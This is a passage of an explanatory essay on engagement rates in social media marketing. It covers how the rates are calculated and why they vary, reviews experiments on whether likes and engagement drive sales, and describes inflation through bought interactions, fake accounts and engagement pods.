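# Engagement Rates as a Measure of Success in Marketing Campaigns and Recommender Systems

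## What an engagement rate measures and how it is calculated

An engagement rate, a statistic from social media marketing, is the number of recorded interactions with a post, account or campaign divided by some count of the people who could have interacted. The interactions are likes, comments, shares, clicks and, in a broader sense of engagement, the time someone spends watching. Marketers usually give the rate as a percentage and use it to judge whether a campaign worked.

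Marketers usually want something other than interactions from a campaign, most often sales that would not have happened without it. Those sales are slow to arrive and hard to trace, so marketers measure interactions instead. A quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the one they care about is a proxy, and the quantity it stands for is its target. The designers of recommender systems use much the same proxy. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, and it learns what to show from clicks, likes and watch time. Its designers may want the user to benefit, which is at least as hard to observe as a sale. To find out whether the proxy misleads both groups in the same way, we first need to examine the engagement rate itself, which is less settled than a precise percentage suggests.

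### Three denominators

Followers are the accounts that have signed up to see a page's posts. Reach is the number of different people who saw a particular post. Impressions are the number of times the post appeared on a screen, so a person who scrolls past it twice adds one to its reach and two to its impressions. Marketers divide by any of the three. Take a post with 900 interactions, from an account with 50,000 followers, that reached 20,000 people and made 30,000 impressions:

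- Rate by followers = interactions ÷ followers × 100 = 900 ÷ 50,000 × 100 = 1.8%
- Rate by reach = interactions ÷ reach × 100 = 900 ÷ 20,000 × 100 = 4.5%
- Rate by impressions = interactions ÷ impressions × 100 = 900 ÷ 30,000 × 100 = 3.0%

All three figures are correct, and simple ratios connect them. The post reached a number of people equal to 40% of the follower count, so the rate by followers is 40% of the 4.5% rate by reach, or 1.8%. Each person saw the post 1.5 times on average, so the rate by impressions is 4.5% divided by 1.5, or 3.0%. The rate by followers therefore depends on both how people responded and how widely the platform distributed the post. If the platform had shown it to 100,000 people who responded just as readily, the rate by reach would have stayed at 4.5%, while the rate by followers would have risen to 9%. The gap can be wide in ordinary cases. A worked example in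 the University of Houston's *Social Media Analytics Guide* gives 5.1% by followers and 25.5% by impressions.

Each way of calculating the rate distorts it differently. Dividing by followers makes small accounts look better and large ones look worse, according to Socialinsider's *How to Calculate the Engagement Rate for All Social Media Platforms*, because most followers of a large account never see a given post. Dividing by reach avoids that problem, but reach fluctuates for reasons the marketer does not control, and a very low reach can produce a very high rate, as Newberry (2026) warns in *How to calculate engagement rate in 2026*. Dividing by impressions lowers the rate, since hardly anyone who sees an advertisement three times will respond to it three times. Newberry, who writes for the software company Hootsuite, recommends dividing by reach for ordinary posts, impressions for paid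 posts and views for video.

The numerator of the rate by reach counts interactions rather than people. Someone who likes, comments on and shares a post adds three, so 900 interactions could come from 900 people or from 300. Even the rate by reach is therefore not quite the share of people who responded, although *Engagements, Reach Engagement Rate, and Impressions Engagement Rate*, a documentation page from the analytics firm Emplifi, describes it that way.

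The engagement rate for several posts can be either the mean of their individual rates or their total interactions divided by their total reach. Newberry and Emplifi both use the mean, which gives each post equal weight regardless of audience size. Suppose one post gets 100 interactions from a reach of 1,000 and another gets 1,000 from a reach of 100,000. The mean of their rates, 10% and 1%, is 5.5%, but total interactions divided by total reach is about 1.1%. With the mean, one small post with a high rate can greatly raise a month's average.

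### What counts as an interaction

The numerator also varies, and Emplifi states that no standard method exists. The lists below come from Emplifi, Meta's *Instagram Media Insights*, X's *About your activity dashboard* and, for LinkedIn, *LinkedIn Content Metrics in Measure*, a help page from Brandwatch, another analytics firm.

| Platform | Interactions in the total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Likes, comments, saves and shares, minus the likes, saves and comments that users take back | Meta |
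| Facebook | Reactions, comments, shares and clicks on the post | Emplifi |
| TikTok | Likes, comments and shares | Emplifi |
| YouTube | Likes, dislikes, comments and shares | Emplifi |
| LinkedIn | Reactions, comments, shares and clicks, plus new follows on promoted posts | Brandwatch |
| X | Clicks anywhere on the post (to open a photo or the author's profile, for example), likes, replies, reposts and follows | X |

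A dislike on YouTube adds as much to the engagement total as a like, and an angry reaction on Facebook usually counts the same as a laughing one. A high engagement rate can therefore mean that people enjoyed a post or that they came to complain about it. X's total also includes acts of idle curiosity, such as opening a photo, which Instagram's total excludes.

Tools can give different engagement rates for the same post. LinkedIn and Brandwatch both divide by impressions, but only LinkedIn counts clicks. Iconosquare's *LinkedIn Analytics* also counts clicks but divides by followers. For a LinkedIn post with a total of 60 reactions, comments and shares, 140 clicks and 10,000 impressions, from an account with 4,000 followers, LinkedIn's method gives 2.0%, Brandwatch's 0.6% and Iconosquare's 5.0%. For Instagram, Gogolan explains in *Instagram Metrics Differences* that Socialinsider's software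 counts only likes and comments on unpaid posts, because outsiders cannot see how often people share or save a competitor's post. Instagram's own total includes likes, comments, shares and saves on both paid and unpaid posts.

Platforms also change the denominators. In August 2025, Meta announced that "views" would replace impressions in its Facebook page data from that November (Lin, 2025, *Page Insights API Updates*). Half a year later, it announced that a count of "viewers" would replace reach by the end of June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *Introducing Graph API v25.0 and Marketing API v25.0*). On 31 March 2025, YouTube began counting every start or replay of a Short, its short video format, as a view, with no minimum watch time. A channel that divides by views will have seen its rate fall that spring even if its audience behaved as before.

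Published benchmarks show how much these choices can change the figures. For TikTok, Newberry gives an average of 1.5%, The Keyword, reporting Socialinsider's data, gives 3.70% for 2025, and Emplifi's *Social media benchmarks* (2026) gives a median of 27.6% for the last quarter of 2025. Differences in the samples alone are unlikely to explain an eighteenfold gap. The 27.6% cannot be a rate by impressions, because the same Emplifi report has airlines leading all industries on TikTok with about 29 interactions per 1,000 impressions, or 2.9%. It is more likely a rate by followers. TikTok's "For You" feed, which is not limited to accounts the viewer follows, supplied more than 70% of video views by the end of 2025, and a brand that has few followers but reaches many viewers will score very high on that formula. The three benchmarks also rank the platforms differently. Newberry puts Instagram,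 at 4.2%, well ahead of TikTok, while the other two put TikTok well ahead.

A rate is therefore most useful for comparing an account with its own past, and only if nobody has changed the recipe in between.

### From exposure to purchase

Behind the use of the rate lies a picture of how advertising works. A person comes across the post, pays it some attention, interacts with it, remembers the brand later and eventually buys. IAB's *As Is Measurement Landscape in the Creator Economy* (2026), from an American trade body for online advertising, lists the industry's metrics in roughly this order: delivery, engagement, effects on the brand, then sales. (Creator marketing, its subject, means paying people with an online following to promote a product.)

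A platform sees some of these links much better than others.

- Exposure: it knows when it served a post, though X, for instance, counts an impression whether or not the person looked.
- Attention: it has partial evidence, such as watch time or the share of views in which people skipped an Instagram reel within three seconds.
- Interaction: it records every instance.
- Memory: it has no record. Researchers have to ask, usually in a brand-lift survey, which compares what people who saw the campaign recall with what a control group recalls.
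- Purchase: it sees sales inside its own shop, if it has one. For the rest, advertisers rely on tracked links, discount codes or agreements to share data. In January 2026, for example, the advertising group Omnicom Media arranged with Meta to connect Walmart's purchase records to Instagram creator campaigns, as Digiday's *The marketers’ 2026 guide to creator marketing, including Duolingo, Ulta and YouTube* reports.

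Interaction is a step in the chain that people can skip. They have to come across a product before they can buy it, but many buy without having liked a post about it. In the worked example, the 900 interactions came from at most 900 of the 20,000 people reached, so at least 19,100 saw the post and did not interact. The rate is informative about sales only if enough of the people who interacted go on to buy, or if their response is a fair sign of what the others thought. A marketer who calls 4.5% a success is assuming at least one of these.

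The length of the chain depends on the product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that one post might sell a beach bag but is unlikely to sell a car. The length also depends on the campaign's aim. Experts interviewed by The CMO Survey, which is run at Duke University, thought engagement suited campaigns meant to build brand awareness, while the share of visitors who buy was a better measure for campaigns meant to sell. They added that companies often fail to match the metric to the goal.

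### Why marketers use it, and for what

Engagement rates are attractive partly because the data are available quickly. X usually updates its counts within seconds, and Brandwatch refreshes a LinkedIn post's figures every 20 minutes for the first month. The platforms supply the data in their own dashboards, whereas IAB describes brand-lift surveys as expensive one-off exercises. The follower-based rate needs only numbers shown on public profiles, so a company can calculate its competitors' rates as easily as its own. *Research Shows Metrics Marketers Think Matter Most* (Delzio, 2015) reports that the analytics company Socialbakers promoted the rate for this purpose. After a 2014 study of 300,000 Facebook posts, Socialbakers switched to recommending the plain number of interactions, because so many brands were paying for reach that the rate no longer allowed a fair comparison between them.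 In December of that year, the research firm Forrester told marketers to stop measuring engagement altogether, arguing that it rarely led to sales.

Marketers have continued to measure engagement. In Sprout Social's *The 2025 Impact of Social Media Marketing* (2025), 68% of marketing leaders said their social media teams measured it to judge effectiveness, compared with 65% for conversion (the share of people who go on to buy or sign up) and 57% for revenue. The survey covered 1,200 leaders worldwide, according to Chief Marketer's *Marketers Are Looking Beyond Top-of-Funnel When Gauging Social Media Effectiveness*. Sprout Social sells software that tracks engagement, and its question was about engagement in general, not the rate. Only 44% of the leaders considered their team expert at measuring social media's effect on the business. For some marketers, engagement has become a goal in itself.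 eMarketer's *Marketers shift social goals from awareness to engagement and reach* cites a PhotoShelter survey in which 63% named raising engagement as a top goal and 23% named sales.

Engagement has a smaller role in other surveys. When Digiday asked marketers for their main measure of success in influencer campaigns, 28% chose impressions and 27% chose conversions. Another 31% chose watch time or click-through rate, which are both forms of engagement in the broad sense. Dudley and Mulhern (2026), in *A Survey of Marketing Professionals Who Use Creator Marketing*, questioned 209 senior marketers that June and found reporting split almost evenly between awareness, campaign sales and conversion rates. It seems that most marketing teams look at engagement and that far fewer treat it as the deciding measure of success.

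Marketers still use engagement rates to decide how to spend money on influencers. Newberry advises them to vet an influencer before paying a fee by dividing the interactions on the person's sponsored posts by their follower count, then calculating the cost per engagement. For example, a $1,500 post that draws 7,500 interactions costs $0.20 per interaction. A creator with half the followers and twice the engagement rate would draw the same 7,500 interactions, and would be the better buy at any fee below $1,500. Buyers have little other information to rely on. In Digiday's survey, 30% of marketers named insufficient data on influencers' performance as their biggest difficulty with such campaigns.

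Brands also base creative choices on these figures. Emplifi found that carousels (posts with several images to swipe through) and reels drew about 44% more interactions on Instagram than single images did, and that shares per person reached more than doubled during 2025. It advises brands to design posts that people will want to share. On budgets, it advises brands that use engagement as a main measure to prioritize TikTok and reduce their effort on Facebook and X. Newberry's table ranks TikTok last of five platforms, so a brand relying on that table would have no such reason to shift its effort.

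## Whether engagement predicts sales

Brands that move their budgets toward whatever earns the most interactions assume that interactions and sales go together, and often they do. Members of Starbucks's Facebook page, for example, spent more at Starbucks and bought there more often than non-members. But the people who like Starbucks most are also the most likely to join its page, and they might have spent just as much without it. Researchers call this a selection effect, a correlation that arises because the people who engage already differed from those who do not. Marketers want lift, the change in sales that the campaign itself caused. A loyal customer who clicks a button and then buys the usual coffee does not increase lift, because they would have bought the coffee anyway.

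### Randomising the like

In *Does “Liking” Lead to Loving?*, John, Emrich and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effect of a like from the fondness for the brand that prompts it. Their five experiments and two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, included more than 14,000 participants. In these experiments, a "like" meant clicking a button to join a brand's Facebook page.

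The first experiment had 767 participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks. Some participants only rated a list of brands, and others privately ticked a box if they liked Coca-Cola. The rest saw a working "like" button for Coca-Cola and were offered nothing, $0.01, $0.05 or $0.50 to click it. The researchers used the payments to vary how many people clicked. If liking a brand improves people's opinion of it, opinions should have risen along with the clicks. The share who clicked rose from 38.8% with no payment to 61.4% at $0.50, but average ratings of Coca-Cola stayed between 4.75 and 5.12 on a seven-point scale across all the groups, a spread that chance could easily produce.

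This experiment alone is a fairly weak test, because even at 50 cents almost four people in ten did not click, which would dilute any effect. John and colleagues therefore ran 15 similar experiments, some with newer brands and some with a delay before the ratings, and pooled all 16. Across more than 6,000 participants, the estimated effect of being asked to like a brand was slightly negative, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and only marginally distinguishable from zero.

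Liking a brand may affect only people who want to like it. To test this, the researchers asked participants whether they were willing to like a brand, then randomised only those who agreed. Some got the like button before answering questions about the brand and others got it afterwards, so the second group's answers show what willing people think before clicking. In an experiment with Pepsi, a third group clicked the button but got a fake error message. All the willing groups rated Pepsi about equally, as did people who had liked it before the experiment. Together, they gave it an average rating of 5.55, compared with 3.93 among unwilling participants.

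An experiment with Coca-Cola added advertising: half the participants watched Coca-Cola commercials before short clips about Greenland. They gave an average rating of 5.11, compared with 4.37 for the rest, so participants were evidently open to persuasion. Clicking "like" did not persuade them, and it lowered the rating from 5.87 to 5.39 among those willing to click it.

The largest experiment measured purchases by giving participants a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or exchange for a Burt's Bees lip balm, which normally sold for about $3.30.

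| Group | Share who bought the lip balm |
|---|---|
| Unwilling to like Burt's Bees | 16.4% |
| Willing, but not yet shown the button | 38.3% |
| Willing, and shown the button first | 36.1% |
| Had already liked the brand | 31.4% |

The randomised comparison, between the two willing groups, found a difference in purchases of −2.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparing the people shown the button with the people who refused would have suggested that the like raised purchases by almost 20 points. Ratings a week later showed the same pattern. When the researchers pooled five experiments of this design, the estimated effect was again slightly negative.

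Likes did not seem to increase sales to friends either. In the last experiment, 728 women liked the page of a small cosmetics brand and each named three friends, who received a coupon for a free sample. Of the friends told that the sender liked the cream, 5.9% used the coupon, compared with 5.2% of those told only that she was sending it and 3.7% of those told that she had liked the brand on Facebook. Even the largest of these differences was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so the experiment does not show that a visible like discourages friends.

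These experiments are limited because most of the participants were paid online workers, and the brand experiments described here followed them for a week at most. A page like also differs from the interactions counted in an engagement rate. It creates a follower, which adds to the denominator of the rate by followers, while a like on a post adds to the numerator. Interactions that take more effort may have a larger effect on sales. John and colleagues cite Manchanda, Packard and Pattabhiramaiah (2015), who studied a company's own online community and attributed about 19% of revenue after its launch to the community. The gain came from members who posted, and members who only read bought no more than before.

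The lip balm figures show that a like can predict a purchase without causing one. People willing to like Burt's Bees bought more than twice as often as people who were not, so a list of likers is a reasonable list of likely customers, but the number of likes is a poor measure of what the campaign added to sales.

### A like as permission to advertise

Another field experiment, published in the same journal and year, found that likes did change behaviour. In *What are Likes Worth?*, Mochon, Johnson and colleagues worked with Discovery Vitality, a South African wellness programme whose customers earn points for healthy behaviour such as exercise. They surveyed new customers and invited a random subset to like Vitality's Facebook page, which most did. They then compared the points of everyone invited with those of everyone not invited, so the result does not depend on who accepted. The sample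 was 7,470 customers, according to Colicev's review of research on likes, *What Facebook Likes Really Mean for Your Brand*.

For four months, Vitality posted on its page as usual, and the invited and control groups earned similar numbers of points. For the next two months, it paid Facebook to show two posts a week to the people who had liked the page. Brannon reports in *Facebook ‘likes’ don’t work like marketers think they do* that the invited group earned 8% more points than the control group during those two months. Colicev puts the gain at about 44 points a month. Facebook shows followers only some of a page's posts, and the researchers think the paid posts worked because people saw them. The effect was strongest among customers who had been least involved with the programme, probably because the posts contained general information that keen members already knew.

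This finding can be reconciled with the work of John and colleagues. In their experiments, people saw the advertising whether or not they had liked the brand. At Vitality, only customers who had liked the page could receive the paid posts, so the experiment compared the combination of a like and advertising with neither. It did not test whether the same advertisements would have worked equally well on customers who had never liked the page. In *The Value of a Facebook Fan* (American Marketing Association, 2017), a summary of their own study, John and colleagues accepted the Vitality finding and took it as evidence that Facebook can work as a platform for paid advertising.

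The Vitality result has two limitations. The study measured points rather than sales, and the paid posts began for everyone at the same time, so a benefit that took four months to build up would have looked much the same. Even so, the result is evidence against judging a page by its likes. The invited customers had liked the page at the start, so a count of their likes would have been about the same in month four, when the page had no detectable effect, as in month six, when it did.

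### Advertisements that hold attention without selling

Marketers want people to watch and share advertisements as well as like pages. In *The Reach and Persuasiveness of Viral Video Ads*, Tucker (2014) examined whether the advertisements that spread furthest are also the ones that persuade. She collected about 24,000 survey responses on about 400 video campaigns posted on YouTube in 2010. For each campaign, half the respondents watched its advertisement and half watched one for an unrelated product, then everyone reported how likely they were to buy the campaign's product. Because Tucker assigned the videos, existing fans could not inflate the result by seeking out the advertisement.

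On average, an advertisement was 10% less persuasive for every million views it had received. For most campaigns, the larger audience made up for this. Tucker estimates that the loss of persuasiveness begins to outweigh the extra viewers somewhere between three and four million views, a level that 6% of the campaigns reached.

Widely viewed advertisements did not fit the pattern if they also drew many comments or if the comments mentioned the product by name. Respondents tended to rate these advertisements as funny and less often as outrageous. Tucker's explanation is that outrageous videos spread because they are shocking, which does little for the product and may harm it. Her evidence is respondents' stated intentions, and with only about 60 respondents per campaign, the estimate for any one advertisement is rough. But the pattern held across several ways of measuring both views and persuasion.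 It also suggests that marketers can learn more from the content of comments than from their number.

Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Engagement That Sells*, developed a similar idea for influencers, using actual sales. Their setting was the Chinese version of TikTok, where sellers paid influencers a fixed fee per video that depended mostly on their followers and engagement. An influencer paid this way has a reason to make a video that people enjoy, and much less reason to put the product in the best part of it. The researchers therefore designed a "product engagement score" to measure how engaging the product itself is within the video. Their working paper, Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), builds the score in three steps:

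1. **Find what is engaging.** The researchers trained a neural network on 10,000 videos to predict how often people shared each one, after removing the variation that the influencer, the product, the sound and the spoken words could explain. For a new video, they calculate how much the network's prediction would change if each pixel changed. A large value marks a spot that drives engagement.
2. **Find the product.** Image-matching software compares a picture of the product with one frame from each second of the video. It gives every pixel a 1 if the product is there and a 0 if it is not.
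3. **Combine the two maps.** The researchers multiply the two values for each pixel, add up the results and divide by the number of pixels in the whole video.

The score is (1/N) × Σ eᵢpᵢ, where N is the number of pixels, eᵢ is the engagement value of pixel i, and pᵢ is 1 if that pixel shows the product and 0 otherwise. Suppose a video has four pixels with engagement values of 8, 2, 1 and 1. The score is 8 ÷ 4 = 2 if the product occupies only the first pixel and 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 if it occupies only the last, even though overall engagement and the space given to the product are the same in both cases.

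To test the score, the researchers needed the lift in sales from each advertisement, which sales records don't show directly. They estimated it by comparing products whose videos went up on different days. Suppose that a product's sales rise from 100 to 130 after its video appears, while sales of products without a new video rise from 100 to 110 over the same days. The estimated lift is 30 − 10 = 20. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the video, sales of both groups would have changed by the same amount. The estimate would be too high if influencers posted just as demand for a product was about to rise. People in the industry told the researchers that influencers did not time their posts that way, and the researchers also adjusted for how often people searched for each brand.

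The test covered 2,685 products, each with a single video, sold on the shopping site Taobao in 2019. Influencers charged an average of 19,530 yuan per video, but posting one produced no detectable lift in sales on average. Videos with higher product engagement scores raised sales more. Going from the lowest score to the highest added an estimated 323,000 yuan to a product's 30-day sales, with a standard error of 117,000. The same comparison for overall engagement gave an estimate of 125,000 yuan with a standard error of 102,000, which is not statistically significant. Showing the product more, regardless of how engaging it was, appeared to reduce sales.

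This does not show that overall engagement is worthless, because the margin of error around its estimate runs from about −74,000 to 325,000 yuan, which includes an effect as large as the score's. The raw correlations are also inconclusive. Likes, comments and shares each had almost exactly zero correlation with sales, but a few top-selling products dominate that calculation. The median product took in 9,446 yuan over 30 days, while the largest took in 272 million. The same skew affects the study's main estimate, that a rise in the score of one hundredth of the scale goes with 2.58% more revenue, because that percentage is relative to the mean, which is 26 times the median.

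The study does establish fairly well that the score contains information about sales that overall engagement does not reliably provide. In a model that included both, along with characteristics of the product and the influencer, the score remained a strong predictor and engagement added nothing detectable. The explanation about incentives also has some support, since scores averaged 28% higher in 77 videos where influencers advertised their own products. *New Research Cracks the Code on Selling Power of TikTok Video Ads* (2025), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that MIT's licensing office has already turned the method into a product, so an independent test would be valuable.

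The score comes from engagement data, since the network was trained on share counts. The shares evidently contained some information about sales, but a simple total mixed it with everything else that made people share the video.

### Posts that please and posts that sell

As with videos, what makes an ordinary post popular should sometimes differ from what makes it sell. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Brands’ Owned Social Media* (Liadeli, Sotgiu and Verlegh, 2023) pools research on what brands publish through their own accounts. It covers 1,641 elasticities from 86 studies, spanning 17 countries and 14 platforms, according to the researchers' summary for the American Marketing Association.

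An elasticity is the percentage change in an outcome divided by the percentage change in its cause. The average elasticity with respect to a brand's social media activity was 0.137 for engagement and 0.353 for sales, so a 10% increase in activity raises engagement by about 1.4% and sales by about 3.5% on average. These averages suggest that social media accounts do more for sales than for engagement, which many managers consider the accounts' main purpose. A brand that looked only at engagement could wrongly conclude that its posts were achieving very little.

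Engagement therefore understates marketing's effectiveness here, though by how much is uncertain. Brands may well post more around product launches and holidays, when sales rise anyway, and a study that does not fully adjust for this will overstate the elasticity. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) found that pooled estimates for advertising in general have shrunk over time, largely because pooling methods have improved. The elasticity estimate of 0.353 could shrink too. It also describes the effect of posting on sales, so a brand cannot use it to estimate how much revenue extra likes would bring.

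Liadeli and colleagues found that emotional posts, such as funny or touching ones, worked best for engagement, while posts about the product and its benefits worked best for sales. As an example of a product post, they cite a recipe Oreo shared on Facebook that used its limited-edition red velvet biscuits. They advise brands to avoid emotional content when the aim is to sell.

Lee, Hosanagar and Nair (2018), in *Advertising Content and Consumer Engagement on Social Media*, found a similar division on Facebook. They classified 106,316 posts by 782 companies, using paid workers to label a sample and software to label the rest. Facebook did not show posts to people at random, so they corrected for its targeting. Posts with humour and emotion tended to get more likes, comments and shares, while posts containing only prices or deals tended to get fewer. Yet posts with deals and promotions tended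 to get more clicks through to the company's site, a step closer to a purchase.

Hosanagar's explanation, reported by the marketing research service WARC, is that likes and shares are public, while clicks are private. People are happy to be seen enjoying a joke, but they don't want to look cheap by sharing a discount, even one they intend to use. An engagement total that adds clicks to likes, as Facebook's does in Emplifi's list, can therefore hide the difference that matters most to a seller. A funny post with mostly likes and a discount post with mostly clicks could have the same engagement rate.

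The two groups of researchers disagree about mixing the styles. Lee and colleagues found that informative posts earned more engagement when they also had some personality, and they recommend combining the two. Their data did not cover sales, so they could not check whether the jokes helped to sell anything. Tucker's results leave that possible, since the funny advertisements in her sample stayed persuasive as they spread. In *On Social Media, Sell Your Brand, Not Your Stuff* (Simmons, 2019), Nair also gives a practical reason for the jokes. Facebook's feed gave priority to posts with good engagement, so fewer and fewer people would see a company's posts if it published only discounts. On that view, engagement is worth having even if it never persuades anyone, because it helps the company's next post reach more people.

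### Where engagement does track revenue

Many studies find a positive relationship between engagement and business results. At a restaurant chain studied by Halloran and Lutz, a customer's positive comment was worth about $41 over three years and a like about $10, according to the University of Florida. Much of this could be a selection effect, since the chain's keenest customers are presumably the most likely to comment. But even if comments do not cause spending, a company can still use them to predict which customers will spend more. Based on these figures, a comment would deserve about four times the weight of a like in such predictions, whereas a standard engagement rate counts them equally.

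The type of product seems to matter too. *Customer engagement in social media*, a meta-analysis, found that customer engagement was related to company performance, and that the relationship was nearly three times as strong for things people buy for pleasure as for things they buy for practical reasons. Similarly, the product engagement score predicted lift for cheap, enjoyable or impulsive purchases, but not for more practical and carefully considered ones. Someone enjoying a video may buy a snack on the spot, but they would take longer to buy a sofa, and by then the video would probably no longer affect their decision.

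Liking may also have more effect when no product is involved. *Social Media and Charitable Fundraising* describes three studies in which Facebook likes made people more willing to contribute to a charity. One varied the number of likes on the charity's page and another varied whether the visitor clicked "like". These results conflict with an older experiment by Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), which Colicev summarises. People who publicly wore a pin honouring veterans later gave an average of $0.34, while people who had the pin in private gave $0.86. A small public gesture may lead to a larger commitment or replace it depending on details that neither set of studies identifies.

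The evidence for engagement as a measure is stronger when a campaign aims at recognition. Colicev also reports research he did with three colleagues on brands' likes, followers and subscribers. Their estimated effect on brand awareness was about twice their effect on the intention to buy, and an even larger multiple of their effect on customer satisfaction. This fits the view of experts in The CMO Survey that engagement suits campaigns meant to build awareness.

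The best evidence in favour of engagement concerns the choice of influencers. For *Revenue Generation Through Influencer Marketing*, Beichert, Bayerl and colleagues (2024) obtained data from a large European company that sells directly to consumers and gives each influencer a separate discount code. The codes linked 1,881,533 sold products, worth over €17 million, to 2,808 sponsored Instagram posts. They also ran three field studies with 319 paid influencers. In both sets of data, influencers with few followers brought in much more revenue per follower, per person reached and per euro spent than influencers with many. According to the researchers' summary, *Influencer Marketing ROI* (2024), the larger influencers brought in six times as much revenue as the smallest but cost 18 times as much. A euro spent on the smallest influencers therefore brought in about three times as much revenue.

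Engagement helps to explain why. Beichert and colleagues looked at the five posts before each sponsored one and measured how much followers interacted with the influencer and how much the influencer responded. Both were higher for small accounts. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third, suggested that this engagement accounted for up to 51% of the relationship between follower numbers and returns. Such an analysis cannot exclude a common cause, such as followers who trust the influencer and therefore both comment and buy, though that would hardly matter to someone choosing whom to hire. A more serious weakness is that some buyers who used an influencer's discount code, and so were counted as coming through that influencer, might have bought anyway.

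A marketer choosing between two influencers with similar audiences and fees therefore has good reason to prefer the one whose followers respond more, much as Newberry advises. But the evidence is about the influencer's earlier posts, while Newberry's method uses interactions on sponsored posts. Those interactions depend partly on whether the influencer made the advertisement funny, touching or outrageous, so a sponsored post can earn a high engagement rate even if viewers barely notice the product.

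## How engagement rates are inflated

A post can earn a high engagement rate from fake accounts or from people who never noticed what it was selling. Raising a proxy without raising its target is called gaming, and engagement rates are easy to game because every interaction adds one to the numerator, no matter who makes it or why. Some influencers and brands buy interactions from fake accounts, trade likes in groups known as pods, or bait real people into responding for reasons unrelated to the product. Others report their interactions selectively.

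### Six hundred bought interactions

Suppose that an influencer's sponsored post reaches 20,000 people, draws 300 real interactions and sells six products through a tracked link. Its rate by reach is 300 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5%. The influencer then buys 600 interactions. The rate becomes 900 ÷ 20,000, or 4.5%, and the post has still sold six products. (If the platform adds the 600 fake accounts to the reach, the rate is 900 ÷ 20,600, which is still 4.4%.)

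The purchase pays off if the brand sets its fees by engagement. At $0.20 per interaction, the price in Newberry's example, it raises the post's apparent value from $60 to $180. Whether the brand notices the purchase depends on what it checks.

| Check | What the brand finds | Does it expose the purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the rate from the platform's counts | 900 interactions, since the platform counted the bought ones too | No |
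| Use a different denominator | A rate three times too high, whether by followers, reach or impressions | No |
| Compare with a published benchmark | 4.5%, close to Newberry's Instagram average of 4.2% | No, and the honest 1.5% would have looked worse |
| Compare with the influencer's earlier posts | A sudden jump | Yes, unless the influencer bought interactions for those posts as well |
| Look at who interacted | Many empty or unrelated profiles | Yes, if the fakes are crude |
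| Count the interactions again a month later | A lower total, if the platform has removed some | Sometimes |
| Count sales | Six sales, or 2% of 300 interactions but only 0.7% of 900 | It shows that the interactions were worth little, but not why |

Counting sales cannot prove fraud, because an honest video that entertains people without selling anything would also have high engagement and few sales. Tracking sales would still stop the brand from overpaying, but many brands don't do it. According to *Influencer Cartels* (Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, 2024), only 19% of firms that used influencers reported tracking sales around 2020, and the share was about 29% in a later industry survey.

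### What fake interactions cost

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, tests platforms by buying fake engagement. For its latest test, the centre set up 28 accounts on seven platforms in autumn 2025, published 126 non-political posts and ordered interactions for them from commercial sellers. The posts received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 fake accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) gives the cost as €252, or roughly 390 interactions per euro, but it gives the same cost for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. If the price is about right, the 600 interactions in the example would cost the influencer around €1.50.

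The researchers then waited to see what the platforms would remove.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought interactions remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (a Russian network) | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

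The platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts on average, compared with 13% in 2024. But engagement rates depend on interactions, which often remain after a platform removes the accounts that made them. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their activity. Bluesky removed more than half and left all their activity. If the post in the example were on X, about 260 of the 600 bought interactions would remain after a month, and the rate would fall from 4.5% to 2.8%. On Instagram, about 504 would remain, and the rate would still be 4.0%.

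Fake interactions are cheap partly because fake accounts are cheap. Most platforms ask new users to confirm a code sent to a phone, and sellers with many SIM cards supply the confirmation for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index that tracks these fees daily. The research behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. One confirmation cost an average of $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for Instagram and X, $0.11 for TikTok, and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat a high price as a sign that a platform defends itself well, but price also depends on what buyers need. That can differ by platform, since WhatsApp, unlike Facebook, shows users' phone numbers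 to other people.

It is easier to count the sellers of artificial engagement than to measure their income. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels on the messaging service Telegram, found 68 channels that advertised artificial engagement and led to 4,051 websites offering to raise metrics on 51 platforms. For the NATO StratCom COE's study, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace cryptocurrency payments to ten sellers and succeeded with four. Their addresses had received about $433,000 in total since 2023, of which $265,261 went to one seller. The true total must be higher, since a seller can use many addresses. Some of the money probably came from political campaigns, because the largest seller's income fell sharply after the 2024 elections. However, in an earlier test, *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*, the centre judged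 that more than 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes.

Even a complete record of sellers' income would not measure the harm to advertisers. In the example, the seller earns about €1.50 and the brand overpays by $120.

### Pods

An engagement pod is a group of real people, usually influencers, who agree to like and comment on one another's posts. To submit a post, a member must first respond to a set number of posts from other members, and software removes members who don't. Because the rules require these interactions, the comments are not evidence that a post interested anyone.

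*The Pod People* (Weerasinghe, Flanigan et al., 2020) was the first large study of pods, groups whose members agree to like and comment on one another's posts. It covered 1.8 million Instagram posts shared in 432 pods on Telegram, many of which anyone could find with a Google search. Half the pods had 156 members or fewer, but the largest had 17,301, and the few with more than 10,000 members accounted for nearly 40% of the posts.

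The researchers also looked at whether pods bring in real attention later. Among the 517 users with enough data, 70% received at least twice as many comments on their other posts after they began using pods, and the average increase was fivefold. Pods may not have caused this increase, because there was no control group and people who join pods may be working hard to grow their accounts in other ways. The researchers also relied on software to decide which later posts had not been in a pod, and it sometimes got this wrong.

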